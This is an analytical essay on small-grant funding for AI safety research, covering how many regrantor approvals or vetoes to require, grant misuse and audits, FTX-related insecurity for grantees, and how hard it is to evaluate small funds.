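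Regrantors who can't talk to each other can each set a higher standard for funding a project. In one version of the model, where harmful and beneficial projects are equally common, the best rule for each of four people is to act only when they estimate that a project is better than neutral by at least the typical error in their estimates. To choose the right standard, a regrantor has to guess how many others are considering the same project.

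Requiring more approvals also blocks unusual projects that would do good. In the table, each of 20 regrantors has a 5 percent chance of approving the harmful tool and a 10 percent chance of approving an unusual but excellent project.

| Approvals needed | Chance the harmful tool gets funded | Chance the odd but excellent project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One of 20 | 64% | 88% |
| Two of 20 | 26% | 61% |
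| A majority of 20 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

A second approval seems worthwhile if the tool would do serious damage, but not if the worst outcome is a wasted $30,000. A majority vote works well in the paper's model, where errors are equally likely in either direction. It works badly for excellent projects that most people underrate, which hits-based giving is supposed to find.

Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. If 20 people can each block a grant, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, they will block about 64 percent of good projects. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most pessimistic person decides for everyone. Their example is the United Nations Security Council.

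A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues against any general rule of conformity. The post argues that loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better methods already stop people from acting alone, so another reason to defer would slow progress. It says anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done more good than harm in the past, since many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, but they answer that unilateral successes may be easier to remember than failures. Some commenters on the post thought caution matters more now because newer technologies can have irreversible effects, and one suggested that people should think independently but act together with others.

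For most small research grants, the post's argument is stronger. A failed test of a lie detector harms almost nobody, and requiring 20 people's consent would stop a lot of useful work. But nobody can recall a tool for removing safeguards once it is public. A funder could require a second opinion only for a short, published list of risks, such as dangerous biology or methods that make AI systems more capable. If that reviewer caught half of the harmful proposals, the 64 percent would fall to 32 percent. The review would delay proposals involving these risks by a few days, and some good ones would be wrongly refused.

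No AI safety funder appears to have published a case where a lone regrantor's grant clearly did harm. The closest case in Manifund's records may be Richardson's worry that the Epoch AI benchmark might speed up AI development. The clearest example in Bostrom and colleagues' paper comes from outside grantmaking. In 1859 Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have released rabbits in Australia, released a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

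### Misused money and missing work

A grantee can take the money with no intention of doing the work, spend it on something else, or start in good faith and give up. Nobody appears to have published data on how often any of these happens with AI safety grants, or a detailed account of a grantee who took the money and disappeared. A donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, committed the best-documented fraud that hurt small grantees.

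According to Sempere's review of early Long-Term Future Fund grants, anywhere from zero to nine of the 23 grantees could have done no work.

Funders have little reason to publish such cases. Publicly accusing someone risks a legal dispute, and admitting to a bad grant may put off donors. Suing to recover $34,000 could easily cost more than that. If the FTX estate's lawyers thought the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing, a fund with two employees is unlikely to sue over a small grant. When the Long-Term Future Fund left grantees out of its public reports at their request, it also made it harder for outsiders to notice if a project never appeared.

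A fund could choose finished grants at random, ask to see code, notes and receipts, and publish the results without names. If it checks 30 grants and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 10 percent. If it checks 100 and finds nothing, the rate is probably below 3 percent. At two hours per grant and $75 an hour, checking 100 would cost $15,000, or about 0.3 percent of the money in BlueDot's 1,362 Rapid Grants. A fund that has made only 29 grants could check them all but would still learn little about misuse in future grants.

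Honest grantees would have to keep better records, which might take each of them half a day. Auditors should check whether grantees did the work, and should accept a folder of failed experiments as proof.

### Living from one grant to the next

Kettnaker had a college that could hold his place for him, but an independent researcher whose grant falls through has nobody to do that. Even when everything goes well, a six-month grant gives her little time for long-term thinking. If the next funder needs eight weeks to decide, she has to apply by the end of the fourth month, before she knows whether her lie detector works. If each renewal has a 60 percent chance, she has a 22 percent chance of staying funded for two years without a break. She can improve her chances by choosing a question she can answer within four months, but that may not be the question most worth answering.

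Slow decisions, like those at the Long-Term Future Fund, make this worse because applicants who need income may take another job before they hear back.

The FTX bankruptcy added years of uncertainty for grantees who had already been paid. In the comments on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a grantee in New Zealand said the limit there is six years, so some risk remained, though they weren't very worried. Another gave the whole grant to charity once the US deadline had passed. A student with more than $150,000 from the Future Fund told Howcroft they were trying to return it and believed that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That estimate may be too high, since by June 2022 the Future Fund had made only 119 grants and investments below $50,000 to recipients of every kind, though it kept making grants after that. These accounts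 illustrate the insecurity, but they come from a handful of people who chose to speak, so we can't tell from them how many researchers gave up because of it.

A funder could promise two more months of living costs to anyone whose grant it doesn't renew, which would give them time to find a job or another funder. For the researcher, that would be $10,000. If the funder turns down 40 percent of renewals, the promise costs an average of $4,000 per grantee, or about 12 percent of her $34,000 budget. A two-year grant would give her much more security, but it would cost $136,000 at the same rate, so the fund could support only a quarter as many people and would lose more money on anyone who stopped working.

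Working alone is also hard, and more money for rent doesn't solve that. A desk in a shared office would put a researcher near colleagues who notice when she is stuck, and might cost $500 a month, or $3,000 for a six-month project. But such offices depend on donors too. Most of the FTX money that Lightcone received went to its offices and to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many independent researchers discuss their work. Habryka says Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023. A researcher could have lost both her grant and her place to work because of FTX's bankruptcy.

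### Funds that nobody has evaluated

Donors who can't judge individual proposals give to a fund whose managers can. They then have to judge the managers, mostly from evidence the funds themselves supply, including success stories chosen in hindsight. Giving What We Can tries to provide an outside check by assessing funds. Since 2023, its Risks and Resilience Fund, which pools donations for reducing global catastrophic risks, has relied on two funds it had assessed. These are the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and both are closing.

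Giving What We Can wanted to complete several new evaluations in 2026, but of the eight candidates it approached, only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was available and ready. Giving What We Can still calls its own Risks and Resilience Fund the best public option for donors who want to follow the latest research on reducing catastrophic risks. It doesn't currently recommend the Transformative AI Fund, which it lists as a promising alternative it hasn't yet evaluated.

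Waiting for evidence delays grants. If the nuclear weapons fund passes its evaluation, it will probably get a share of what donors give to the Risks and Resilience Fund from October 2026. The rest, or all of it if the nuclear fund doesn't pass, will wait until other evaluations finish in early 2027. Normal quarterly grants are expected to resume from the second quarter. Giving What We Can thinks this is better than deciding sooner with less information. That seems right for an organisation that exists to vet funds, though the delay could outlast the researcher's whole experiment.

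Giving What We Can's new evaluations assess whether a fund is among the most cost-effective places to give, and the organisation accepts that it may still find none to recommend. Its own research team would then probably choose the grants, after consulting experts. Donors would have a sensible fallback, but Giving What We Can would be making grants as well as evaluating grantmakers, so somebody else would need to check its choices.

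Small funds are also hard to evaluate because they make too few grants for an evaluator to distinguish their results from luck. Suppose 48 percent of a fund's grantees do at least as well as expected, the rate in Sempere's table, and 30 percent of similar applicants would do as well without its money. An evaluator would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The Transformative AI Fund's seed money would pay for only about 29 grants the size of the researcher's. By the time a fund like this has made 110 grants, its staff may have changed, and evaluators could learn little about the new team from the old team's results.

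To make a fair comparison, a fund has to compare its grantees with applicants who were about as good but got no money. A fund that uses a lottery for proposals near its cutoff creates such a group. It then has to find out what the applicants who lost did, although they have no obligation to report back. Paying 110 of them $100 each to answer a short questionnaire two years later would cost $11,000, and several small funds could split the cost and share the data.
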